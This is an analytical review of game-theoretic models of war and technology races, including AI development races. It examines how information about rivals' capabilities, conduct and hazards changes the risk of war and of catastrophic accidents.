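A country with gas or masks wins about 57 percent of the time on average, so it is optimistic. But in equilibrium, only countries with gas attack. If a country with masks faces a rival with gas, there will be a war whatever it does. Its own choice matters only against rivals without gas, and masks don't help against them. Two countries with masks therefore stay at peace even though both are optimistic. A country with gas will also attack a country that has neither gas nor masks and is pessimistic. Fey and Ramsay concluded that mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war.

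Five of the nine possible pairings end in war. If each country could see what the other had, the number would fall only to four. Two countries with gas would leave each other alone, but a country with masks would now attack one with gas because it would know that it would probably win. Accurate information reduces the number of wars so little because the terms of peace are fixed at half each. If the countries could also bargain, every pair could find a division that both preferred to war.

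The theorem is sound, but it applies only to rivals who can each insist on peace, and few states can count on that. When a dissatisfied side can attack, private information about strength can still cause war, whether or not both sides are optimistic. This part of Blainey's argument holds, and it implies that reliable information about capabilities would prevent some wars, though it may be hard to say which ones. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a coin came up heads. Researchers have therefore looked for the effect in statistics on many disputes.

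### When both sides know that power is shifting

Powell noticed an odd implication of these models. If war is costly and both sides know everything, a state that is content with what it has will always prefer to buy off a dissatisfied rival, however much the rival wants. Britain did not behave like this in the 1930s. It made concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, Britain became increasingly confident that he wanted more than it was willing to give, so what it learned made war look more likely.

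Powell therefore set uncertainty aside and studied commitment problems, in which a bargain that both sides would accept fails because one side could not be trusted to keep it later. Suppose that A and B have something worth 1 to divide in every period, and that each values a payoff in the next period at 0.9 of the same payoff now. The whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. A's chance of winning a war is 0.6, but both sides know that it will fall to 0.3 in the next period and stay there. The winner of a war takes the whole stream, and the damage lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 in every period afterwards.

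If A fights now, it can expect (0.6 − 0.1) × 10, or 5.0. To keep the peace, B can offer A everything in the first period, which is worth 1. From the second period on, B could get (0.7 − 0.1) × 10, or 6, by fighting, so it will never leave A with more than 4. The most that A can get from peace is therefore

1 + 0.9 × (10 − 6) = 4.6.

A attacks, although war is wasteful. War gives A 5.0 and B 3.0, whereas a promise of 55 percent for A in every period would give them 5.5 and 4.5. But A could not trust B to keep this promise, because B could get 6 by fighting in the next period. Under Powell's general condition, peace fails when the amount the rising side can secure by force grows by more than a war would waste. Here, the 6 that B could get next period is worth 5.4 today, which is 2.4 more than the 3 it would get from war now. This increase is larger than the 2 that war would destroy, so no peaceful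 settlement is possible.

Neither side has misjudged the other's strength or motives. A could choose to fight even without fearing a later attack by B, since, as Fearon pointed out, a declining state may fight to avoid the peace terms it would otherwise have to accept. If A wrongly believed that its chance would stay at 0.6, it could settle for half the prize and discover its decline too late. In this example, accurate information about future capabilities makes A better off but also causes the war.

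Such a war also depends on when A expects the shift. Suppose it is two periods away. If A takes 0.6 of the prize now and fights next period at the old odds, it gets 0.6 + 0.9 × 5.0, or 5.1, slightly more than it would get by fighting at once. B also gains from the delay. So A has reason to wait, but only until the last period before the shift.

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, modelled a similar problem, in which one state works on a nuclear weapon and its rival has to estimate how close the weapon is to completion. By the reasoning above, learning the truth may persuade the rival to wait if it wrongly thinks the bomb is nearly ready, or to attack if it wrongly thinks the bomb is many years away. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations to superintelligence and argues that commitment problems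 in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it.

Power can also shift because one side misses its chance to strike first. Suppose A wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks and 0.4 if B does, and both know this. If war costs each side 0.1, A needs at least 0.6 to refrain from attacking and B needs at least 0.5, just as when they disagreed about their chances. More information can't help here, because both sides already know the odds. Fearon doubted that the first-strike advantage is often so large. He thought it more often narrows the range of possible deals and so makes other problems, such as bluffing, more dangerous.

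### The cost of staying armed

A state may have to pay for arms year after year to deter an enemy, though most bargaining models treat arms as free. If deterrence costs more in the long run than a war to remove the threat, the state may prefer the war even if it is confident that deterrence would work. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might force the United States to consider starting a war at the best moment it could choose.

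Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, modelled two states that know each other's capabilities and motives and can build weapons, attack or do neither in each period. They either fight at the start, because the race ahead would be too expensive, or arm until neither could win by secretly building one more unit. If an attacker needs one and a half times as many weapons as the defender, identical states stop at three units each, because at two each, a state that built one more would have enough to attack. If an attacker needs only 1.1 times as many, they stop at eleven each.

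These levels depend on how quickly each side notices what the other is building. If a state could add three units before its rival responded, both would need seven units instead of three to feel safe, given the ratio of one and a half. Fast, reliable information about conduct therefore lets the race stop sooner, even between states that would attack if they could.

Accurate information could also help avert a preventive war. In the earlier example, suppose that B limits its new strength so that A's chance of winning falls only to 0.35 instead of 0.3. Peace can now be worth up to 5.05 to A, which is just enough to stop it from attacking, and B gets almost 5 instead of the 3 it could expect from war. Fearon noted in 1995 that a rising state may gain by giving up some of its strength in this way. But A has to be able to check that B has limited its strength.

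Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argued that arms control often fails because inspectors who check an agreement also learn a state's weak points. Suppose a treaty would save a state 0.05 in military spending, but the inspectors' findings would raise its rival's chance of winning a war by 0.08. Both ends of the bargaining range would move by 0.08 in the rival's favour, so the state can expect to lose more in the next dispute than it saves. Coe and Vaynman found this problem among the great powers between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. During the Cold War, satellite reconnaissance eventually let each superpower count the other's missiles without entering its bases. Because a state that intends to comply may still refuse inspections, a refusal is not reliable evidence of cheating.

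## Models in which knowing the gap raises the danger

The risk of an accident in a technology race depends on how careful each side chooses to be, and that depends partly on what it knows about its own capability and its rival's. Armstrong and colleagues' model of teams racing to develop the first powerful AI shows how knowing more can make teams less careful.

### A race that the higher score always wins

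Each team in the model has a capability x, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum of µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds the technology. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster, whatever precautions the losers chose.

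A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The number e is the team's enmity, or how much worse it finds a rival's safe victory than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind which team wins safely, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

The maximum, µ, determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, two rivals are usually too far apart in capability for this to change the result. If µ is close to 0, cutting corners is almost the only way to win, and in equilibrium the teams take hardly any precautions.

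### Safety in the three cases

Suppose there are two teams and neither knows even its own capability. They are in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same safety and each has an even chance of winning. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth es to it, because it gets s on average instead of (1 − e)s. The cut therefore gains it εes/µ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε whenever the team wins, which happens half the time, so it costs ε/2. The gain and the cost are equal when

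s = µ / (2e).

If this exceeds 1, both teams take full precautions. With n teams, each has a 1 in n chance of winning, and n replaces the 2.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A cut in safety costs a team something only if it wins, and a weak team seldom wins, so weak teams have the least reason to be careful. With two teams, the equilibrium is

s = x / (1 + e),

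again up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, a team with a capability of 0.6 chooses a safety of 0.3. Strong teams take more care, but they cannot take full advantage of their strength. Because weak teams cut more corners, the scores lie closer together than the capabilities do, and a small cut gets a team past more of its possible rivals. When e and µ are both 1, the most capable team possible chooses a safety of 0.5, which is what every team chooses when nobody knows anything.

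If both teams know both capabilities, the leader only has to make sure that the laggard does not want to overtake it. Suppose the leader chooses a safety of s. The laggard can win only by reducing its own safety to just below s minus the gap in capability, and its project would then succeed with about that probability. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if

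s − gap > (1 − e)s, or s > gap / e.

The leader chooses a safety of gap/e, or 1 if the gap is larger than e. Being more careful would let the laggard overtake it, and being less careful would add risk with no benefit. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated that the laggard's safety is 1 − e times the leader's, which is just low enough to stop the leader from being more careful. If e is 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 chooses a safety of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70 percent of the time. Two teams that know they are exactly level take no precautions.

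Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have gives the following probabilities of disaster.

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

In every row, the race is safest when the teams have no information. In the second row, publicity is more dangerous than secrecy. Publicity makes a quarter of races completely safe, because the leader in those races is at least 1 ahead. But in 19 percent of races the teams are within 0.2 of each other, and the chance of a disaster is then at least 80 percent.

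In the last row, public information is safer than private information. With public information, a leader now needs an advantage of only 0.5 to take full precautions, and a quarter of leaders have at least that much. With private information, a team would need a capability of 1.5, and no team has more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave this exception out of the abstract, where they state that the danger increases the more the teams know, but they note in the body that public information can be safer when µ and e are low.

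### When publicity is worse than secrecy

If µ is at least 1 + e, the risk with two teams is (1 + e)²/(3µ²) under private information and e/µ − e²/(3µ²) under public information. Publicity is therefore worse when

µ > ((1 + e)² + e²) / (3e).

Emery-Xu and colleagues print this condition with a cube in place of the first square, but the cube does not follow from the two risk formulas. Publicity becomes worse when µ is above about 1.67 if enmity is 0.5, and above about 4.1 if enmity is 0.1. If enmity is 1, the formulas for smaller values of µ put this threshold at exactly 1, so the two risks are equal in the first row of the table.

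When capability matters a lot, public information tends to be more dangerous than private information. The teams only have to be close in capability for a race to be dangerous under public information, whereas under private information both must be weak, because the winner takes risks only if it is weak. If µ doubles, two teams are about half as likely to be within a given distance of each other, but only a quarter as likely both to be below a given capability.

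The same reasoning explains why adding teams can raise the risk under public information but lower it under private information. If µ is 6 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk under public information from 8 to 19 percent, because the best two of five are likely to be closer together. Under private information the risk falls from 2 to 0.5 percent, because the best of five teams is seldom weak.

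Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to share more of what they know when µ and enmity are low, and to keep it to themselves when either is higher. They added that secrecy could prevent teams from building the trust needed for an agreement. In the 2016 journal version, they said the paper's practical lessons depended on whether the results would persist in more realistic models.

### Adding luck

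A small advantage is rarely enough to guarantee that a team will be first to make a discovery. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore kept most of the model but gave the side with the lower score some chance of winning. In their version, which has two states instead of n teams, a state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is its score minus its rival's. The number m is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues. If two states have equal scores and one of them then reduces its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 55 percent when m is 2, to 65 percent when m is 6 and to 88 percent when m is 20.

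Two states that know they are level no longer abandon all precautions. If one cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4 instead of jumping to certainty. Setting the gain equal to the loss, as before, gives a safety of 2/(me). With an enmity of 0.9, the states take full precautions if m is 2, but choose a safety of 0.37 if m is 6 and 0.11 if m is 20.

The size of the gap still matters. Setting m to 6 and enmity to 0.9 in their equations for public information gives these results.

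| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 50% | 63% |
| 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 67% | 55% |
| 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 75% | 41% |
| 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 83% | 12% |

Publicity thus has two opposing effects. Rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, mainly because the leader can be careful with little risk of losing its lead, while rivals who discover that they are close cut corners to get ahead. Whether publicity makes races safer on average depends on which effect is larger.

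Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated the risks for µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. Private information is riskier than public information when m is below about 6, and less risky when m is above that. When m is close to 0, there is no risk in any of the three cases, because cutting corners hardly helps.

The order changes because level rivals respond strongly to decisiveness. If they know they are level and m falls by half, they double their precautions, up to the maximum. A weak state that does not know its rival's capability responds less, because its rival may also be weak, in which case cutting corners could still win it the race. If it is in fact too far behind for this to be worth the risk, it never finds out.

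With the example's values of µ and enmity, public information is clearly worse than private information only when decisiveness is high but not extreme. In the limit where the higher score always wins, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49 percent in both cases.

Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that, in this model, private information, where each state learns only its own capability, never makes the race safer than no information, whatever the decisiveness. In the example, the risk with no information is zero until m reaches almost 5, about 5 percent when m is 6, and 20 percent in the limit. A state that does not know whether it is strong or weak has an even chance of winning, so it has more to lose by being careless than a state that knows it is weak.

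This result seems hard to use, because a developer cannot easily avoid learning its own capabilities. The choice between secrecy and publicity is more practical. Emery-Xu and colleagues think publicity is likely to help early in a race, when nobody knows which approach will work, and to do harm near the end, when everyone knows what remains to be done. They expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures, as they believe it did during the development of the atomic bomb. If so, a permanent commitment to either openness or secrecy may be unwise.

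*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a similar contest. A side that races gets a boost equal to the safety it gives up divided by the technological uncertainty, so halving the uncertainty doubles the boost.

### Enmity and other people's accidents

More enmity never makes a race safer in either model. Emery-Xu and colleagues say enmity may be high because the states are already bitter rivals, or because the technology is so powerful that losing the race would be very harmful. They think states developing a new fighter jet are unlikely to cut many corners, even against a bitter rival, because coming second would do them little harm.

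Information about the technology can therefore change enmity in this sense, even if the rivals' feelings about each other stay the same. Suppose two teams with publicly known capabilities learn that losing would be half as bad as they had thought, so enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. In the first model, with µ at 1, the risk of disaster then falls from 67 to 42 percent.

The risk is higher if the loser can also cause a disaster, for example by testing an immature version of the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues studied this by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer of them. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, the values used above give a risk, in the limit of high decisiveness, of 20 percent when only the winner's safety counts and 56 percent when both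 states' safety counts equally.

A state may also face a rival that cares less about disasters than it does. The state then takes fewer precautions than it would against an equally cautious rival. Better information about the rival's capabilities would not solve this problem, which comes from the rival's preferences.

### Which assumptions matter

The original model's most dangerous result is that evenly matched rivals take no precautions. This comes from a discontinuity in the chance of winning, which *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 essay on the forum LessWrong, compares to a cliff. If the side that spends slightly more on capability is certain to win, a side that is slightly behind can go from certain defeat to certain victory by taking a tiny extra risk. It will always do so, and then its rival will do the same.

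The essay removes the cliff by letting the chance of winning change smoothly. A side should then move resources from safety to capability only if

(relative fall in its chance of a safe result) / (relative rise in its chance of winning)

is less than the share of value it expects to lose if the rival wins instead. For example, suppose that both sides have a 50 percent chance of winning and an 80 percent chance of a safe result if they win. By cutting corners, one side could raise its chance of winning to 55 percent, a relative rise of 10 percent, while its chance of a safe result would fall to 76 percent, a relative fall of 5 percent. The ratio is 0.5. Cutting corners is a mistake if the side's enmity is 0.4 and worthwhile if it is 0.8.

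Any uncertainty about who will win helps to smooth the cliff. The essay points out that this includes uncertainty about the other side's capability, which helps to explain why secrecy can be safer than publicity in the original model. If luck already smooths the cliff, secrecy makes less difference. The finding of Armstrong and colleagues therefore depends partly on the absence of luck, and few real races are free of it.

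Both models also assume that the race ends when one side wins. One reader of the essay thought the real pressure comes from smaller rewards along the way, because a company with nothing profitable to show cannot pay for a large research team. In that case, coming second is less of a disaster, but competitors also have some reason to hurry at every stage.

A prize for the winner alone can keep a race going even if everyone knows how dangerous it is. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe harms all players equally, whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when a player compares acting first with letting a rival act first. A player who expects a rival to deploy a dangerous system tomorrow gains no protection from the catastrophe by waiting, and loses the prize. In this model, a higher known risk widens the range of conditions in which players deploy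 even though they expect to lose by it. The result depends on a player being unable to make the world safer by holding back. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the winner can reduce the risk by taking more care, and sometimes does.

The teams also choose their safety only once. In *ai arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that a laboratory might become much more careful if its leaders believed their current work could cause a catastrophe. The reader saw this as a reason to doubt that teams are better off not knowing their own capabilities. The objection is a good one, because a team that does not know how close it is to building something dangerous will not know when to start being careful. The model leaves this out because care matters at only one moment, and every team knows when that is.

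In a race with many rounds, rivals can also react to what they see each other do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes Fudenberg and Koh's model of such a race, in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

Another reader, in an earlier discussion called *A model of AI development*, objected that the model includes a developer's gains from skimping on safety but not the damage accidents would do to its reputation. Carmakers, for instance, fit air bags because their customers want them. A developer with a reputation to protect would lose more by skimping on safety, although this matters less if the first serious accident might be too catastrophic to recover from.

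Finally, Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both states know how decisive the race is. If two level rivals with an enmity of 0.9 both believe that decisiveness, m, is 6 when it is really 2, each will choose a safety level of 0.37 instead of taking full precautions. Hype about rapid and certain progress can therefore make a race more dangerous even if each side is right about the other's capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a state that believes decisiveness is low may still cut corners if it thinks its rival believes decisiveness is high. Better information about the technology, shared by both sides, would be the remedy in both cases.

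In an online summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observed that the top AI laboratories regularly published their results and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to the original model's predictions. They suggested that uncertainty about the path of development could explain this. But the laboratories' behaviour is weak evidence for their own model, because laboratories might invest in safety to protect their reputations, or because they do not see one another's success as a disaster. They also warned readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including theirs, and to check its assumptions against real races.

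### Laggards who gamble

In both models, a wide gap makes the race safer if everyone knows about it. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that such a gap does not always make the race safer when states can either use a technology now or wait until they know how to use it more safely. A state that is behind may decide that it cannot wait.

As a simplified example, suppose that a laggard is certain to lose if it waits, and that the leader will then win safely. If the laggard gambles by using what it has now, it has a 20 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a 70 percent chance of losing to a leader that wins safely. On the same scale as before, the laggard gets 1 − e by waiting and 0.2 + 0.7(1 − e) by gambling, so it will gamble if its enmity is above 1/3. If its chance of winning is only 2 percent, it will gamble only if its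 enmity is above 0.83.

The most dangerous laggard is one that badly wants to stop the leader and is close enough to have a real chance. If it catches up, it may have a good chance of winning without using a technology it does not yet understand, so the shared risk falls. A less hostile or less capable laggard does not use the risky technology while it is behind, but may start if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues conclude that closing a gap can raise or lower the shared risk.

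This complicates the case for telling rivals how far apart they are. A hostile state that wrongly thinks it is level with the leader may wait, then start to gamble when it learns that it is behind. If it learns instead that it is hopelessly behind, it may give up. A report that the leader is ahead could therefore lead one laggard to gamble and another to give up, depending on how far behind each is and how much it would mind losing.

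Safety research can also raise the danger, for a related reason. Suppose the laggard has an enmity of 0.25, so it prefers to wait. Researchers then find a way to halve the chance that its use of the technology would cause a disaster, from 10 to 5 percent, without changing its chance of winning. Gambling is now worthwhile at any enmity above 0.2, so the laggard uses the technology, and the risk of a disaster rises from zero to 5 percent. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation and expect it when rivals are not yet using the riskiest technologies. If the laggard was going to gamble anyway, the same discovery would halve the risk.

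None of these models lets the rivals make an agreement, although a leader can often offer a laggard something in return for dropping out. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, studied pacts in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries with it. Some of these pacts need no outside enforcement, because both sides do better by keeping them. When the rewards of being ahead are high, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap. Knowing the gap could then help the rivals judge whether a bargain is possible, as well as how hard to race.

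## Models of races in which rivals can see each other slow down

Most real races last for years, and a side that slows down may hope that its rival will notice and do the same. Information about a rival's conduct then matters as well as information about its capabilities.

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that develop a dangerous technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. Advancing the frontier risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, but this risk disappears once both have stopped. Both firms know how large the risk is, and in the basic model each sees immediately when the other stops.

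### Why a visible stop can end a race

Suppose that my rival has stopped. If I go on, further development would raise my profits, but it might also cause a disaster that destroys them. Once the hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) grows high enough, I would rather stop than build a lead. In the model, that level of hazard is the ceiling. If we are both still racing when we reach it, each of us knows that if one stops, the other will see this and stop too. Neither has to fear being left behind, and going on together would only add risk, so we both stop. In every equilibrium, the race ends at or before the ceiling.

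In one of the paper's examples, the two firms share a prize that grows as they develop the technology. The ceiling is

(1/κ) × ln((β + γ/2) / λ₀),

where β is the growth rate of the prize, γ is how strongly a lead increases a firm's share, λ₀ is the hazard at the start and κ is the hazard's growth rate. With β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, the ceiling is 2.5 × ln 4, or about 3.5 units of time. A firm whose rival had never left the starting line would stop at about 1.9.

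A ceiling does not make the race safe. In this example, two firms that race to it have a 78 percent chance of causing a disaster on the way, compared with 44 percent for the firm without a real competitor. Seeing each other does not help them stop much sooner, because a firm that stops well before the ceiling lets its rival carry on and take the lead.

### When news of a stop travels slowly

The firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and it remains exposed to the risk the rival is creating. If the rival takes long enough to notice, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, although the firms may also manage to stop.

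The delay may have to be very long for racing forever to be an equilibrium. In another of the paper's examples, with time measured in years, racing leads to disaster after one year on average. Stopping together is worth ten years of current profit to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.2 years, and stopping while the rival races forever is worth 0.7. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. If the firms discounted future profits at 50 percent a year instead of 10, the threshold would be three years.

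When news travels faster than this, every equilibrium in the example ends with both firms stopping, but each would still like the other to stop first. A firm that waits can gain only a little extra progress before it learns that its rival has stopped. The shorter the delay, the smaller this gain, and the less the firms overshoot the point where they would have stopped with instant news.

### How much the rivals trust each other

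Stopping visibly does not help a firm if its rival would ignore it. *Racing to Ruin* therefore includes a chance that the rival is a firm that never stops. Trust is the probability that the rival is instead a reasonable firm, which would stop if it saw the other firm stop.

When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. When trust is moderate, reasonable firms can agree to stop at the same time, but they may race forever because neither is willing to stop first. When trust is high, stopping first is worthwhile, which limits the chance that two reasonable firms will race forever.

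Faster detection can worsen outcomes before it improves them. Suppose each firm in the last example thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is reasonable. A firm that stops when its rival never does loses 0.44 years of profit compared with racing on. Because such a rival is about 11 times as likely as a reasonable one, a firm will stop only if stopping gains it at least 4.8 years of profit when the rival is reasonable.

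| Average delay before a stop is noticed | Gain from stopping on an agreed date instead of waiting for proof | Gain from stopping first instead of racing on | What can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.4 | 1.4 | Both stop on the agreed date, or both race forever |
| 1 year | 3.1 | 3.5 | Both race forever |
| 3 months | 1.1 | 6.5 | One stops first and the other follows |

When news of a rival takes three years to arrive, waiting for proof that the rival has stopped is too dangerous, so both firms can keep to an agreed stopping date. When it takes one year, each firm would rather wait for proof, so neither stops. When it takes three months, a firm can risk stopping first because a reasonable rival will soon follow. Even then, there may be equilibria in which two reasonable firms race forever, though with a probability of at most 56 percent.

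The firms need so little trust in this example because stopping together is worth much more than racing. If trust were above about 12 percent, there would be no harmful middle range, and if it were below about 5 percent, even instant detection would not prevent the race. Better information about conduct therefore helps most when each side already has some reason to believe its rival would respond to it.

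### Waiting for safety to catch up

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot start again. Fudenberg and Koh dropped this assumption in a later model, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), where each firm can change its speed at any time and knowledge of how to make the technology safe advances at a fixed speed. There is no risk until the leading firm gets ahead of this knowledge. The risk then continues until the knowledge catches up, even if both firms pause.

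Fudenberg and Koh compare a pattern in which both firms always race with one they call pacing. In pacing, firms that are level advance only as fast as safety does, and a leader may slow down to let its rival catch up so that they can pace together.

To see when each pattern is an equilibrium, suppose a year of racing raises a firm's own profit by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent. Safety advances at half the speed of racing, the firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year, and the hazard is constant whenever they are ahead of safety. If the firms start level with each other and with safety, their expected payoffs, in years of current profit, are as follows.

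| Hazard | Both race forever | Both pace forever | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percent a year | 4.2 | 4.0 | Racing only |
| 9 percent a year | 3.4 | 4.0 | Either racing or pacing |
| 12 percent a year | 3.1 | 4.0 | Pacing only |

Between the boundaries of 5 and 10 percent, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. At 9 percent, a leader one year ahead of a rival that always races gets 3.45 by racing too and 3.40 by pacing until the rival catches up. At 12 percent, slowing down for a while is worthwhile even against such a rival, because the safe interval is worth more than the lost lead.

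Faster progress on safety also favours pacing. If safety advanced at three quarters of racing speed, the boundaries would fall to 2.5 and 5 percent, because firms would give up less growth by keeping to a safe pace. By contrast, in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, safety research could lead a laggard to use a technology it would otherwise have avoided.

A firm may also have systems that it has not yet released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore studied what happens if rivals can see a firm's capabilities only after a fixed lag. With a lag of two years, a firm that secretly races while its rival keeps pacing can gain a lead equal to a year of racing before the rival finds out. The rival may then start racing too, but it will not catch up.

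In the example, pacing can be sustained with a lag of up to about 11 months if the hazard is 6 percent, and up to about six years if it is 9 percent. Above 10 percent, pacing can be sustained however long the lag is, and below 5 percent it cannot be sustained at all. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the lag. Information about unreleased capabilities would then support restraint, because it would also show how the firms were behaving.

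### Learning how dangerous the technology is

In both models, firms usually race less when they learn that the hazard is higher than they thought, and they race more when they learn that it is lower. In the example with a ceiling of 3.5, doubling the hazard lowers the ceiling to 1.7, and halving it raises the ceiling to 5.2.

| True hazard | Chance of disaster if the firms race to 3.5 | Chance of disaster if they know the truth and race to the new ceiling |
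|---|---|---|
| Twice what they thought | 95% | 63% |
| Half what they thought | 53% | 83% |

Reassuring news can therefore make a disaster more likely even when it is true. This also happens in the pacing model, where two firms that are pacing because they think the hazard is 12 percent will start to race if they learn that it is only 4 percent. Alarming news does not always stop a race. If two racing firms learn that the hazard is 9 percent rather than 4, pacing becomes possible, but they still have to coordinate.

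The news also has to come early enough. If the hazard is 9 percent, two level firms that have raced ahead of safety for more than about 15 months will not pause to let safety catch up. The pause would last as long as they had already raced, and during that time they would not grow and would still be at risk. If the hazard is 12 percent, the limit is about 22 months.

*Racing to Ruin* describes an exception for dangers that persist after everyone has stopped. A firm then compares the growth in its profits with

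(growth of the hazard) / (discount rate + current hazard).

Suppose the discount rate is 5 percent and the hazard rises by one percentage point a year. If the hazard is already 5 percent, the firm stops when further development would raise its profits by less than 10 percent a year. If the hazard is 15 percent, the firm continues until that growth falls below 5 percent, because it is less likely to survive to earn later profits. News that the background hazard is higher can therefore prolong a race.

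### How bad a disaster would be

The effect also depends on whether the players learn that a disaster is more likely or that it would do more damage. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, learning about the damage does not slow the race. Suppose that deploying a system costs 10 and has a 50 percent chance of winning a prize of 100. Otherwise it causes a disaster in which each player loses 200. On average, a player gets −60 by deploying first and −100 by letting its rival do so. A player that expects its rival to deploy will therefore go first, although both would do better if neither deployed. The paper calls the conditions in which this happens the suicide region.

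If the loss from a disaster is 1,000 instead of 200, the payoffs become −460 and −500, so going first is still better by 40. But if the chance of success falls to 5 percent, the player would spend 10 for an expected prize of 5, so it would rather let its rival go first.

The paper concludes that a "warning shot", meaning a serious but survivable accident, would deter the players only if it led to new rules that changed their payoffs. This seems too strong, because such an accident would probably make developers less confident that their next system would be safe, and in the paper's own formula lower confidence makes them less willing to deploy.

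Learning that a disaster would be worse can even speed up the race if a player thinks it is more careful than its rival. If it puts its own chance of success at 50 percent and its rival's at 40, its incentive to go first grows by a tenth of the harm a disaster would do, or by 20 in the first case and 100 in the second. Both players may think they are the more careful one, though they cannot both be right. A reliable comparison of their safety would remove this incentive for at least one player.

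*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds instead that governments can have reason to pause if the potential catastrophe is large enough. Suppose that two governments are level, losing the race is worth nothing, and a side that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win. With low technological uncertainty, a government that races against a pausing rival wins 82 percent of the time. Racing is still not worth the risk if a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, a government should pause even if its rival races. Between those values, each should pause only if the other does.

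The two papers disagree because restraint achieves nothing in the suicide region, whereas in the moratorium model two governments are safe if both pause. The suicide region therefore describes a race in which no player responds to a rival's restraint. Better information about rivals' conduct might help players escape it if they were willing to respond.

Governments may behave differently when one is ahead, even if they agree about the danger. In one example, the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both sides raced or both paused, and a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good. The leader prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard prefers to race because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The result is a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. Each side chooses only once in the model, so the leader cannot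 respond when it sees the laggard racing.

### Discouraged laggards and shared discoveries

Economists studied how competitors respond to each other's progress long before they added the risk of disaster to their models. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) asked when a firm that is behind will give up. In their simplest model, a firm's chance of making a discovery rises with its experience, and research is profitable for one firm but not for two if both continue to the end.

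A tiny head start is then enough to drive the other firm out. The leader will be the first to have enough experience that continuing is worthwhile even against a competitor. Once it reaches that point it will never quit, so the laggard would lose money by staying. Since both firms can foresee this, the laggard drops out at the beginning, even though it might have made the discovery first by luck.

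The laggard has more reason to stay in the race if it can overtake the leader. This can happen, for instance, when the research has two stages and the laggard may complete the first before the leader does. Firms that are nearly level then compete hard, but once one gets far enough ahead, the other drops out. Harris and Vickers also modelled discouraged laggards in the 1980s.

Slow information can also keep a laggard in the race. If the leader does not immediately see how hard the laggard is working, the laggard may catch up before the leader can respond. Fudenberg and colleagues found that as this delay shrinks towards zero, a tiny lead again becomes enough to end the competition. Where research is dangerous, the end of competition may let the leader take more care. But a state that fears domination may not give up as easily as a firm that would lose only a patent.

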